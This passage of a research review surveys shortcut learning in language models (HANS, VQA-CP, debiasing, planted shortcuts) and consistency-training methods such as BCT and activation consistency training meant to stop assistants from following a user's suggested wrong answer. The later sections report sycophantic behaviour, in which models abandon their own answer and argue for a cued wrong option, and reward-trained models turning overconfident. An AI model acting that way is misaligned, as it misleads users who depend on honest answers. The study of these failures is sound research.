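Different runs may also learn different solutions, rather than just relying on the same shortcut to different degrees. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) took the five best and five worst of McCoy, Min and Linzen's models on lexical overlap and tested blends of their weights. Blends of two models that relied on overlap tended to work well, but blends of one such model with one that didn't rely on overlap tended to work badly.

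### Choosing settings on the test set

Debiasing methods have settings, such as the power γ in debiased focal loss, that researchers normally choose on a development set kept separate from the test set. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues point out that HANS has no development set. MultiNLI is a poor substitute. Zhou and colleagues found that during training, accuracies on MultiNLI and SNLI had correlations above 0.95 with each other but much lower correlations with accuracy on the challenge sets.

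If a researcher tries five settings on the test set and reports the best, the score partly reflects luck and tuning to that test. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tried five values of γ on HANS, and their best score was 2.7 points higher than with the default. Zhou and colleagues also gained 2.7 points, using ordinary BERT with no debiasing. They used 80% of HANS to choose which saved version of each model to keep, then tested on the other 20%, and average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 64.3%. Because they tested on separate items, luck can't explain that gain. But the two parts share templates, so the result doesn't show that the chosen models would do better on other tests of word overlap. Even so, the gain is more than half as large as the one from product of experts.

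Visual question answering, where a model answers questions about an image, is a more extreme case. The answer to most questions that start "Is there a" is "yes", so models learn to guess from the wording. The benchmark VQA-CP is meant to penalize such guessing. Its makers grouped questions by their first few words and their answer, then assigned whole groups to either training or testing, so an answer that is common for a given opening in training is usually rare in the test.

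Teney and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, showed that a method can exploit this construction. They wrote a program that ignores the image and guesses at random, favouring answers that were rare in training for questions with the same opening. It got 83% of the yes/no questions right, against 73% for the best earlier method in their comparison, Clark and colleagues' learned-mixin.

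They also trained a real model with a penalty for giving the correct answer when the image had been swapped for a random one. The setting λ controls the penalty's strength.

| Accuracy (%) | Held-out training data | VQA-CP test, all | Yes/no questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 64.7 | 38.8 | 43.0 | 44.0 |
| λ = 5 | 59.3 | 51.2 | 75.1 | 46.0 |
| λ = 12 | 54.2 | 55.4 | 83.9 | 44.2 |
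| Random guesses, inverted | 24.4 | 31.8 | 83.3 | 0.0 |

The last two columns are parts of the VQA-CP test. "Open" questions exclude those answered by a number.

Choosing λ by the overall test score gives λ = 12, which raises that score by over 16 points. Accuracy on open questions, where avoiding a common answer isn't enough, rises by only 0.2 points, and accuracy on data like the training set falls by more than ten. The weaker penalty did better on both of these last two measures. Most earlier authors missed this kind of loss because they measured ordinary accuracy after retraining on the original, more balanced dataset. By that measure, the stronger penalty lowers accuracy by only 2.7 points.

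This trick works less well on HANS because half its pairs are true entailments, so a model that never predicts entailment scores only 50%. A study that reports only the misleading half lacks this safeguard. Tests of consistency training have the same weakness if they use only wrong cues, since a model that learned to avoid whatever option the cue names would look perfectly robust. If researchers use held-out cue types to decide when to stop training, those types are no longer fully held out.

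### Data from other sources

Challenge sets can also exaggerate how much a model relies on a shortcut. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) compared two groups of sentence pairs with high word overlap but no entailment. Models trained on MultiNLI got 56.2% of the pairs from HANS right, but 93.6% of those from MultiNLI's development set. Many HANS pairs depend on passives or on words such as "probably", which are rare in this role in MultiNLI. A model may therefore fail HANS because the grammar is unfamiliar, and a gain on HANS may partly come from learning that grammar.

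Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on ten datasets that don't share SNLI's biases. Debiasing against hypothesis wording raised scores on all ten, by 0.7 to 1.7 points with debiased focal loss and by 0.2 to 3.8 with product of experts. However, they used labelled examples from each dataset to choose its debiasing strength from seven options, while ordinary BERT had no such setting to adjust. The gains therefore show how much debiasing can help when labelled data from the new dataset is already available.

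Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) report a less favourable comparison in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*. Their benchmark, BOSS, has five tasks, each with one large training dataset and three test datasets from other sources. They favoured test datasets that differed in meaning from the training data and caused large drops in accuracy. For NLI, models train on MultiNLI and are tested on ANLI, whose hypotheses people wrote to fool a model; ContractNLI, which uses legal contracts; and WANLI, which was written partly with GPT-3. Only ContractNLI is natural text in the usual sense.

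They compared ordinary training with five methods:

| Method | MultiNLI | ANLI | ContractNLI | WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.4 | 36.2 | 37.1 | 63.3 |
| Random word edits | 65.6 | 34.5 | 46.3 | 46.4 |
| Small adversarial changes to word representations | 89.8 | 36.1 | 40.9 | 63.6 |
| Focal loss | 89.2 | 36.5 | 39.3 | 63.3 |
| Label smoothing | 89.7 | 36.5 | 39.4 | 62.9 |
| Ensemble from Clark and colleagues | 77.7 | 35.2 | 17.8 | 17.8 |

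Across all five tasks, only the adversarial changes helped on more than half of the datasets, and the ensemble was the worst method. Yuan and colleagues conclude that ordinary training remains a strong baseline.

This is weak evidence against shortcut debiasing, because the ensemble is the only one of the five methods that uses a bias-only model. (The focal loss here reduces the weight of examples that are easy for the main model.) The ensemble's results also look faulty. It lost 12 points on MultiNLI, where Clark and colleagues' own versions lost at most 1.2, and it scored exactly 17.79% on two unrelated datasets. A fair test of targeted debiasing on BOSS would need a better implementation. The comparison does suggest that general-purpose robustness methods rarely help much on new sources of data.

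### Better pretraining as an alternative

Liu and colleagues also tested larger models without any debiasing. RoBERTa-large has about three times as many parameters as BERT-base and was trained on about ten times as much text.

| Test set | BERT-base | BERT-base debiased against overlap | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 63.8 | 71.0 | 80.0 |
| Hard SNLI | 72.2 | 71.4 | 80.0 |
| Surface patterns | 73.9 | 70.1 | 79.2 |
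| Misleading words | 65.4 | 64.2 | 77.0 |
| Word replacement | 85.6 | 87.8 | 92.4 |
| Swapped sentences | 82.6 | 81.7 | 88.6 |
| Ordinary MultiNLI | 83.5 | 82.8 | 89.9 |

RoBERTa-large gained more than twice as much on HANS as the debiased model, and it improved on every other test too. Part of this improvement comes from being better at NLI in general. The gap between HANS accuracy and ordinary MultiNLI accuracy halved, from 20 points for BERT-base to 10 for RoBERTa-large. On surface patterns, where the wording of the hypothesis misleads, the gap was 10 points for BERT-base and 11 for RoBERTa-large. Better pretraining therefore made errors rarer on both shortcuts but reduced the extra difficulty only on HANS.

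Pretraining also affects which shortcuts a model uses. When Ravuru and Srivastava edited surface patterns out of MultiNLI examples, they found that patterns tied to contradiction affected BERT but not RoBERTa-base.

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) investigated why pretraining helps. They focused on MultiNLI's few counterexamples to the overlap rule, counting 727. They removed increasing numbers of non-entailment pairs, starting with those that had the most overlap. HANS accuracy fell steadily, and with 6.4% removed, most pretrained models did no better than chance, like a model with no pretraining. Removing the same number of random examples did no harm.

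So pretraining let the models learn more from the few training examples that contradict the overlap rule, rather than teaching them to ignore overlap. Tu and colleagues also found that these examples take longer to learn. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, but its HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth. Standard training stops after three or four passes, so some of the poor HANS scores in earlier studies came from stopping too soon.

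The benefit did not extend to PAWS, the paraphrase challenge set. A BERT model without pretraining scored 40.6%, BERT-base 36.1% and RoBERTa-large 39.5%. The training data includes 247 non-paraphrase pairs whose two sentences use the same words, but PAWS sentences are over twice as long as those in HANS and have more complex grammar. When Tu and colleagues trained directly on each challenge set, models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS, even with all 11,990 training examples.

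As a remedy, they proposed training on several related datasets at once, which improved accuracy on the challenge sets without hurting ordinary accuracy. Most of the gain again came from learning more from the counterexamples. For consistency training, the question is whether the training data contains any examples that contradict the model's habit of following other cues. If every training pair uses "I think the answer is B", the data contains none, and better pretraining would have to help in some other way.

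Greater ability can even lower accuracy on adversarial examples at first. As Yuan and colleagues increased model size and training, MultiNLI accuracy rose, while ANLI accuracy fell before it rose. They suspect that moderately capable models have learned shortcuts such as word overlap but have not yet learned the task.

### What larger and newer models still get wrong

In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) trained 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters on standard datasets and tested them on datasets commonly used to measure robustness. On 14 pairs of training and test datasets, at least one model scored over 90% on ordinary data and lost no more than three points on data from another source. Those tests had become too easy to be very informative about robustness.

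Several challenge sets remained hard. These are the best scores by any model that did well on ordinary data:

| Challenge set | Best score | Drop from ordinary data |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap | 98.9 | None |
| HANS, subsequence | 70.3 | 21.9 |
| HANS, constituent | 71.2 | 21.1 |
| Hard SNLI | 85.5 | 6.6 |
| SQuAD with distractor sentences | 84.1 | 9.7 |
| PAWS | 50.9 | 42.2 |

The best model had nearly solved the test cases for the lexical overlap rule, but not those for the two more specific versions of it. Larger models did better up to a point, but Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues found little evidence that even larger ones would close the remaining gaps. Changing the training data helped more. A T5 model with 11 billion parameters, trained on WANLI instead of the older datasets, scored only 78.3% on ordinary WANLI items, but its accuracy held up on every part of HANS and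 on hard SNLI.

Large models that are prompted rather than trained on an NLI dataset don't learn MultiNLI's shortcuts in the same way, but some still fail the tests for them. The 530-billion-parameter model in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) scored 51.6% on HANS with no examples in the prompt. Its score rose to 60.0% and then 73.2% as the researchers added examples, while the much smaller GPT-2 stayed near chance.

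*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) tested chat models of that period on several shortcuts. Most of them handled lexical overlap best. On constituent pairs, Gemini-Pro's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 47.2%, below chance. GPT-4's accuracy fell by 15 to 35% on pairs with misleading negation, depending on the prompt, and by up to 15.6% when only the writing style changed. Accuracy was usually lowest when irrelevant phrases came at the start of a sentence.

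Fine-tuning on the old datasets still produces the old shortcut. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), ordinary fine-tuned models predicted entailment for 94.7% of HANS pairs, although only half are entailments. When the researchers added a formal diagram of each sentence's meaning to the input, the models overpredicted non-entailment instead, predicting it for about 87% of pairs.

Small current models also struggle without fine-tuning. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports 52.3% on HANS for Gemma 3 1B, a billion-parameter chat model. Strengthening the parts of the network that track certain long-distance grammatical links raised this only to 54.9%. GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro are several generations old and Gemma 3 1B is small, so these scores are a poor guide to the strongest assistants of 2026, which may well handle HANS easily.

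## When ignoring one cue should carry over to another

In most experiments so far, fixing one shortcut had little effect on the model's reliance on other shortcuts or slightly increased it. Whether to expect the same from consistency training depends on why those fixes did not carry over. Learning to ignore one feature may have no effect on whether the model ignores another. Or, worse, the training may still reward the model for using the shortcuts that remain.

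### Invariance to one named feature

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give a precise definition of ignoring a feature. Let Z be something that should not affect a model's prediction, such as the type of cuisine in a restaurant review. Let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had the value z and nothing else had changed. A model f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

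f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

A sentiment classifier that meets this condition gives "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food" the same score. The definition refers to a particular Z, so a model can be invariant to a user's guess and still favor an option because it has a black square beside it.

Ordinary datasets contain only one version of each text, so researchers can't check the definition directly. Veitch and colleagues derive a testable condition that depends on how the data arose. In MultiNLI, crowd workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a given label, so an invariant model's predictions must be independent of Z among examples with the same label. If the label is instead a reaction to the text, such as helpfulness votes on a review, and a common cause links the label to Z, the predictions must be independent of Z across all examples.

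When Z was negation words, penalizing violations of the first condition greatly improved BERT's accuracy on the worst-scoring group of MultiNLI items, with little loss of overall accuracy. Choosing the wrong condition can make the model more sensitive to Z, as it did on one set of product reviews.

Even the right condition does not guarantee invariance. Consistency training avoids this problem by comparing clean and cued prompts directly.

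### Uninformative features and ignored features

Balancing a dataset makes a feature uninformative, meaning it no longer predicts the label. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses toy restaurant reviews to show that whether a feature predicts the label is a separate question from whether it affects the right answer.

Suppose 80% of pizza reviews are positive and 80% of sushi reviews are negative. The word "pizza" then predicts the label, but changing "the pizza was delicious" to "the sushi was delicious" doesn't change the right answer. Now suppose "was delicious", "wasn't disappointing", "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious" are equally common. Neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" predicts the label on its own, but changing either one reverses it, so a model that ignored both words could only guess.

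Like the word "pizza", the cue "I think the answer is B" may predict the right answer without affecting it. Eisenstein gives a reason to ignore such features even when they are predictive: correlations vary between settings more readily than the meanings of words do. For instance, a doctor and a first-year student might both write "I think the answer is B" about a medical question, but the doctor is more likely to be right.

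### Irrelevant features and insufficient ones

Joshi, Pan and He make a related distinction in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*. They ask two questions about a feature and a label:

- *Necessity*: if an example has the feature and the label, how likely is the label to change when the feature is replaced?
- *Sufficiency*: if an example has neither, how likely is adding the feature to produce the label?

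A feature that scores low on both necessity and sufficiency is irrelevant. One that scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency is needed, but doesn't determine the answer alone. The last row below applies their definitions to a prompt cue, a case they did not discuss.

| Feature | Necessary? | Sufficient? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| "!!" after a hypothesis | No | No | Irrelevant |
| Negation, for contradiction | Often | No | Needed but insufficient |
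| Word overlap, for entailment | Often | No | Needed but insufficient |
| "I think the answer is B" | No | No | Irrelevant |

For example, "The differential will not grow" contradicts a premise about the differential compounding over time, and removing "not" removes the contradiction. Likewise, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but not "The teacher paid the doctor", which shares fewer words with the premise.

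Joshi, Pan and He tested what balancing achieves for each kind of cue by training RoBERTa-large on MultiNLI subsets where all labels were equally common. Models did about equally well on examples with and without "!!", whichever they had trained on. But models trained only on pairs with high overlap did poorly on pairs with low overlap, especially entailments, even though overlap had not predicted the label in training. The two groups require different knowledge. A high-overlap entailment may depend on knowing that "whole week" means "entire week", while a low-overlap one may depend on knowing that northern Canada is cold. Erasing overlap from the model's internal representations also lowered accuracy sharply, while erasing "!!" made little difference.

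Consistency training against a user's bare guess has a simpler goal than debiasing against word overlap, which may partly explain why it reduces reliance on its cue so much more. The goal is less simple for other cues. A user's argument for answer B might contain a valid step, which a model would miss if it ignored the whole argument.

### How far balancing can go

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) argues that balancing cannot remove every shortcut. Its toy sentiment dataset has four training examples: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can still memorize that "very good" is positive and then misread "not very good".

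Balancing word pairs as well would remove this shortcut, but it would also remove the evidence that "not" reverses the meaning. If a dataset's longest text has n features, balancing every combination of up to n features leaves nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate amount of balancing would remove all the shortcuts and still leave the task learnable.

They also doubt that complete balancing is desirable. People rely on default assumptions when the context is incomplete, for instance that someone who receives a gift is happy. A model trained on data that balanced out such assumptions would have no defaults to use in these cases. A user's guess can similarly help an assistant that doesn't know the answer, but consistency training trains the assistant to ignore it.

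One reply is that researchers don't need to balance every feature. Schwartz and Stanovsky themselves accept that balancing removes some shortcuts and can improve generalization. On Eisenstein's account, researchers should use knowledge of the task to identify features that predict the label without affecting it, and leave alone words like "not" that do affect it.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) adds that a model can tolerate some leftover shortcuts. In its linear model, the real evidence and each shortcut add or subtract a fixed weight. The model is right whichever way the shortcuts point, as long as the evidence outweighs the remaining shortcuts combined. If the evidence has a weight of 2.5 and three shortcuts have weights of 1.4, 1.0 and 0.5, removing the largest shortcut is enough, because the other two add up to only 1.5.

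This answers the charge that balancing is futile, but not the worry about default assumptions.

### When one cue replaces another

Imagine a model that answers yes-or-no questions using only two cues, a user's guess and a black square. The two always point to the same answer, which is right 80% of the time. Code each cue as +1 for yes, −1 for no and 0 if absent. In a *logistic* model, the cues add up to the log-odds of a yes:

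log-odds = (guess weight × guess) + (square weight × square)

To match the data, the weights must add up to ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. The data do not determine how to divide this total, since the cues never disagree. A small penalty on the squared weights favours an even split of 0.69 each, because the squares then add up to 0.96, compared with 1.92 when one cue has all the weight. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) reports similar behaviour on synthetic data, where a squared penalty spread weight across a shortcut and the features correlated with it, while a penalty on absolute weights put all of it on the shortcut.

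If we set the guess weight to zero and refit the model to the labels, the square weight rises from 0.69 to 1.39. When the square appears alone, the probability of the answer it points to rises from 67% to 80%. Measured as a fraction of each cue's original weight, the reduction in cue following is 1 for the guess and −1 for the square, so the transfer ratio is −1.

This substitution occurs because the cues are redundant. If each cue were right 80% of the time but they were independent given the label, each would start with a weight of 1.39. Removing the guess would leave the square's weight at 1.39, so the transfer ratio would be 0.

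Even then, the square could cause more errors than before. Suppose the question contributes 1.0 towards the right answer, the guess adds 1.39 and the square subtracts 1.39. The total is 1.0 and the model is right, but without the guess the total falls to −0.39 and the model is wrong. Alavi shows that removing a shortcut can harm particular groups of examples in this way, although it never lowers accuracy on the worst group. More errors on an untargeted shortcut therefore don't prove that the model gives it more weight.

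### When two cues share a gain

Suppose instead that both cues act on the answer through one internal multiplier, or *gain*:

log-odds = gain × [(guess weight × guess) + (square weight × square)]

If training lowers the gain by 80% and changes nothing else, both cues lose 80% of their effect and the transfer ratio is 1. But training on the guess alone can also lower the guess weight, which doesn't change the square's effect. Gradient descent changes the gain and the guess weight each at a rate proportional to the other, so the smaller one shrinks by a larger percentage.

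The following table shows what happens when training in small steps removes 80% of the guess's effect. In every row, gain × guess weight starts at 1.

| Starting gain | Starting guess weight | Fall in gain | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 79% | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 55% | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3% | 0.04 |

A shared pathway makes transfer possible but doesn't guarantee it, because training may mostly change how the model detects the trained cue and leave the shared part almost unchanged. There is some evidence of such a pathway in assistants. Gupta and colleagues found that a few attention heads carry several kinds of cue to the answer.

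### Predictions for consistency training

Chua and colleagues' version of consistency training uses the loss

loss = −log p(clean answer | cued prompt)

where the clean answer is what the model itself gave without the cue. Related methods match the model's internal activity instead. As the formulas in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) show, both kinds of loss include only the prompt versions chosen for training. Gupta and colleagues note that ignoring the cue minimizes the loss for each of the four methods they tested.

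The predictions below are inferences from these losses and the two toy models, not experimental results.

If the cues have separate weights, consistency training on the guess should push the guess weight to zero and leave the square weight at 0.69. The square is absent from the training prompts, so its weight receives no gradient. Even if the square appeared in both versions of a prompt, the target answer would already reflect its influence, so training would not increase its weight. In contrast, refitting on labels doubled the square weight, because the square could help predict the label once the guess was gone.

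A model in consistency training also has less need for another shortcut, because it has already produced the target answer from the question alone and the cued prompt still contains that question. A model trained on labels may be unable to do the task without shortcuts.

If the cues share a gain, the same training should also weaken the square's influence, by an amount that depends on where the change occurs. The toy models predict a transfer ratio between 0 and 1, whereas substitution produces negative values. The loss has no term for other cues, so any positive transfer must come from parts of the model that the cues share.

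Real networks can behave differently. Changing many weights at once can accidentally strengthen the effect of an untrained cue. If developers later train the assistant on a reward that favours agreement with users, that training would again push it to find a substitute cue.

### Planted shortcuts

Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, tested for substitution by planting two shortcuts in each of six datasets and debiasing BERT against only one. In one task, BERT saw two sentences that differed in one word, such as "What the group hate most is the sickness" and the same sentence with "illness", and had to tell whether the two words were synonyms or antonyms. The targeted shortcut replaced "hate" with "like" in most synonym pairs and with "love" in most antonym pairs. The hidden shortcut added "What we think" or "What we believe" to the start of each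 sentence, usually the same phrase for both sentences if the words were synonyms.

They measured reliance on a shortcut as the share of predictions that matched the label it pointed to, so 0.5 means no reliance and 1 means complete reliance. Without debiasing, reliance on the targeted shortcut was between 0.85 and 0.99. Reweighting and product of experts brought it close to 0.5 on every task. Reliance on the hidden shortcut changed as follows, averaged over five runs:

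| Task | No debiasing | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two numbers | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Compare two sums | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Check whether sums are divisible | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Synonym or antonym | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Logic with "and" and "or" | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Resolve a pronoun | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

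Reweighting and product of experts increased reliance on the hidden shortcut in all six tasks. The model came to depend on it almost completely in the divisibility and pronoun tasks, where its accuracy without shortcuts was about 50%, no better than chance, so it had no other way to predict the labels. Reliance rose only slightly in the number comparison task, where accuracy was about 94%. The logic task was an exception, because reweighting raised reliance from 0.64 to 0.90 even though BERT solved the task perfectly without shortcuts.

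These increases can occur even if the hidden shortcut's weight stays the same. The measure averages over test items where the targeted shortcut agrees with the hidden one and items where it disagrees. Suppose a model can't do the task and gives the targeted shortcut a weight of 2 and the hidden one a weight of 1. When both are present, the targeted shortcut decides every answer, so only half the answers match the hidden one. If debiasing removes the targeted shortcut's weight, all the answers match the hidden shortcut, though its weight is still 1. Tests of consistency training usually show one cue at a time, so this kind of unmasking should not affect them much.

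Confidence regularization is the closest of the three methods to consistency training because its targets come from a model's own outputs instead of the labels. It raised reliance on the hidden shortcut in three tasks and lowered it in the other three. Ravichander and colleagues describe debiasing as consistently increasing this reliance, which fits the other two methods but not this one. When reliance is measured as the amount above 0.5, the transfer ratio for confidence regularization was about 0.6 for pronouns, 0.5 for sums and 0.1 for logic, and negative for the rest. This gives some support to the prediction that training on a model's own outputs creates less pressure to substitute another shortcut. The support is limited because the model that supplied the targets had learned both shortcuts, and because confidence regularization lowered accuracy on comparing two numbers from 94.5% to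 85.5%.

Removing a shortcut also did not teach the model a task it couldn't do. When Ravichander and colleagues planted only the targeted shortcut, all three methods greatly reduced reliance on it, but accuracy on the divisibility and pronoun tasks stayed near 50%.

Alavi found a similar pattern in images. He trained a network to distinguish cats from dogs in pictures with eight planted shortcuts, such as a coloured border, and randomized four of them during training. Accuracy then fell by 42 points on pictures where only the other four shortcuts pointed to the wrong label. Alavi concludes that robustness did not transfer. In his theory, such losses occur because the network no longer gets support from the randomized shortcuts, so they don't show that it gave the other four more weight.

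Substitution can also occur when chat assistants are trained with a reward that remains in place. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to maximise a reward model's score minus a length penalty. The responses became shorter, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Training moved the model towards other features that the reward model still favoured, whereas a consistency target does not reward such features.

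None of these experiments tests the shared-gain case well. Researchers design the planted shortcuts to be separate, and a model is first exposed to them in the task's training data. Assistants already follow many kinds of cue before consistency training begins, so these cues have had more opportunity to become linked.

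## How consistency training works, and its authors' tests on new cues

The most direct way to measure transfer between cues is to train an assistant against one cue and test it on others. Chua and colleagues did this with *bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT), training against one cue and testing on eight held-out types. Other researchers have since developed methods that match something other than the model's written response, but most tested mainly on the cue they had trained against.

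### One question through BCT

One of Chua and colleagues' examples is a multiple-choice question about oil spills and the nutrients available to plants. BCT turns it into a training example as follows:

1. GPT-3.5 receives the clean prompt and reasons step by step. It writes that oil spills usually reduce the available nutrients, and answers A.
2. A program adds a sentence in which the user suggests a randomly chosen option, in this case B. Before training, GPT-3.5 responds to this cued prompt by arguing that oil can break down and leave more nutrients overall, and answers B.
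3. The program pairs the cued prompt with the response from step 1.
4. Fine-tuning makes that response more likely when the model sees the cued prompt.

For a response made of tokens (words or pieces of words) y₁ to y_T, the BCT loss from the previous section becomes

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | cued prompt, earlier tokens of y)

Nobody checks whether A is correct. On BIG-Bench Hard, one of the training datasets, GPT-3.5's step-by-step answers were right only 59% of the time, which made many of the targets wrong. BCT trains the model to repeat those wrong answers even when the user suggests the right one. Because the suggestion is random and sometimes correct, the model can't do well by always avoiding the option the user names.

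Chua and colleagues varied the trained cue by having GPT-4 write 64 paraphrases, adding a negated version ("I don't think the answer is…"), and putting the cue in different places in the prompt. They trained on 10,000 cued examples, half with reasoning and half with only an answer, and mixed in 10,000 ordinary instructions with GPT-3.5's own responses.

### Eight held-out cue types

The test questions came from datasets outside the BCT training data, so both the cue and the questions were new. Chua and colleagues averaged results over eight fine-tuning runs. They also trained a control model on the same amount of text, using clean prompts and the model's own clean responses, to measure the effect of further training on its own outputs without any cue.

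The table shows how much more often the model gave a particular wrong answer with the cue than without it, in percentage points. For "Are you sure?" and answer order, it shows how often the model changed its answer.

| Cue | Before | Control | BCT | BCT ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 | 0.14 |
| Same question shown earlier with a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 | 0.29 |
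| "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 | 0.34 |
| Black squares beside answers | 52 | 34 | 21 | 0.41 |
| Irrelevant fact about an option | 14 | 12 | 6 | 0.42 |
| Examples that judge bets by their outcome | 34 | 33 | 25 | 0.73 |
| Wrong answer planted in the assistant's voice | 33 | 32 | 25 | 0.74 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 | 0.89 |
| Order of the two answers being compared | 51 | 48 | 49 | 0.95 |
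| *Average of held-out types* | 43 | 38 | 27 | 0.63 |

BCT cut biased reasoning by 86% on the trained cue and by 37% on the held-out types, so the transfer ratio is 0.37 ÷ 0.86, or 0.43. The control cut it by 28% and 12%. If we measure BCT's effect relative to the control instead of the original model, the reductions are 81% and 29%, and the transfer ratio is 0.36.

The control also has a ratio of 0.43 (0.12 ÷ 0.28), even though it never trained on a cue, because further training of any kind reduced the model's tendency to follow a user's suggestion more than its tendency to follow other cues. The evidence that BCT transfers is therefore that it reduced cue-following on the held-out types more than the control did. This difference was statistically significant for every held-out type except answer order.

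The 37% figure also gives more weight to cues that were initially strong. Weighting the eight proportional reductions equally gives an average of 40% and a transfer ratio of 0.47. By any of these calculations, BCT transferred much better than debiasing against word overlap, which had a transfer ratio of at most 0.13 for hypothesis wording.

Much of this transfer depended on varying the trained cue. When a model was trained on only one version of the user's suggestion, the average for held-out types was 0.80 of its original level, not far below the control's 0.88. If that model resisted the trained cue as well as the main model did, its transfer ratio would be only 0.23. One possible explanation is that varied wordings train the model more strongly to resist whatever the different cues share.

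The quantity of cued data mattered less. With 2,000 cued examples among 100,000, the held-out average was 0.66. It was 0.70 when the cued examples contained answers without reasoning, even though the tests still asked for reasoning.

A held-out cue's similarity to the trained cue did not predict how much BCT would reduce its effect. BCT reduced the effect of an answer planted in the assistant's voice by 26% and that of a wrong label on an earlier copy of the question by 71%, though both cues present a particular option as correct. The effect of black squares, which contain no statement about the answer, fell by 59%, although the control accounts for more than half of that reduction.

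Chua and colleagues suggest reasons for the two weakest results. An argument for a wrong answer gives the model faulty steps to copy, whereas the other cues probably work by drawing it towards an option. Answer order adds no text for the model to ignore, and it has no clean version because the answers must appear in some order.

Several test prompts included a warning about the cue. For instance, the prompt with the wrong label included an instruction to ignore incorrect labels. The results may differ for cues without a warning.

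The trained model also did not always answer correctly when it resisted a cue. With the wrong label present, BCT raised accuracy from 35% to 48%, still 11 points below the trained model's accuracy on clean prompts. But BCT also reduced biased answers that were backed by coherent reasoning. Chua and colleagues read 971 responses to questions from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, without knowing which model had written them. The share that defended the cued answer with coherent reasoning fell from 27% to 15%, compared with 22% for the control.

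BCT did not make the model more consistent across different wordings of the same question. When Chua and colleagues asked each question in ten wordings, the entropy of the answers rose slightly, from 1.01 to 1.10 bits, for both BCT and the control. Accuracy on clean prompts fell by about a point, much as it did for the control. On tasks that required the model to repeat a user's mistake, accuracy fell from 52% to 45%, which suggests that the model had started to ignore some text it should have used. The main tests used only wrong cues, so they don't show whether BCT also makes the model ignore correct ones.

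### Matching activity inside the model

BCT trains the model's written response. *Activation consistency training* (ACT), which Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduced, trains the model's internal state as it reads the prompt. At each token, a language model keeps a list of numbers called the *residual stream*, which every layer reads and adds to. If h is this list after a given layer, then

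loss = average over layers and tokens of ‖h(cued prompt) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²

h₀ comes from the model before training and stays fixed. The average covers only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end. This shared ending includes the question and its options if the user's guess comes before the question, but may contain little more than formatting if the guess comes last. Training on all token positions made the model behave erratically.

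Irpan and colleagues first checked that the idea could work without training the model. While the model read the cued prompt, they copied in its activity on the clean prompt. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. When they copied only one layer's activity, it avoided the suggestion 65% of the time.

*Attention consistency training* (AttCT) matches a different part of the model. An *attention head* determines how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes the current one, using weights that add up to 1. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, train these weights to be the same with and without the cue:

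loss = average over layers, heads and tokens of JSD(a, c)

JSD(a, c) = ½ Σ a log(a ÷ m) + ½ Σ c log(c ÷ m)

In these formulas, a is the clean prompt's attention weights, c is the cued prompt's, and m is their average. JSD, the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, is 0 when the weights match and never exceeds log 2, which keeps training stable. The aim is to stop the cue from drawing attention away from the question.

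Irpan and colleagues trained five models against a user's wrong suggestion and tested them on the same kind of cue, with new questions from MMLU. These are the percentages of questions on which the model avoided the suggested answer:

| Model | Before | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 64.0 | 61.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 82.4 | 80.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 80.1 | 79.5 |
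| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 |

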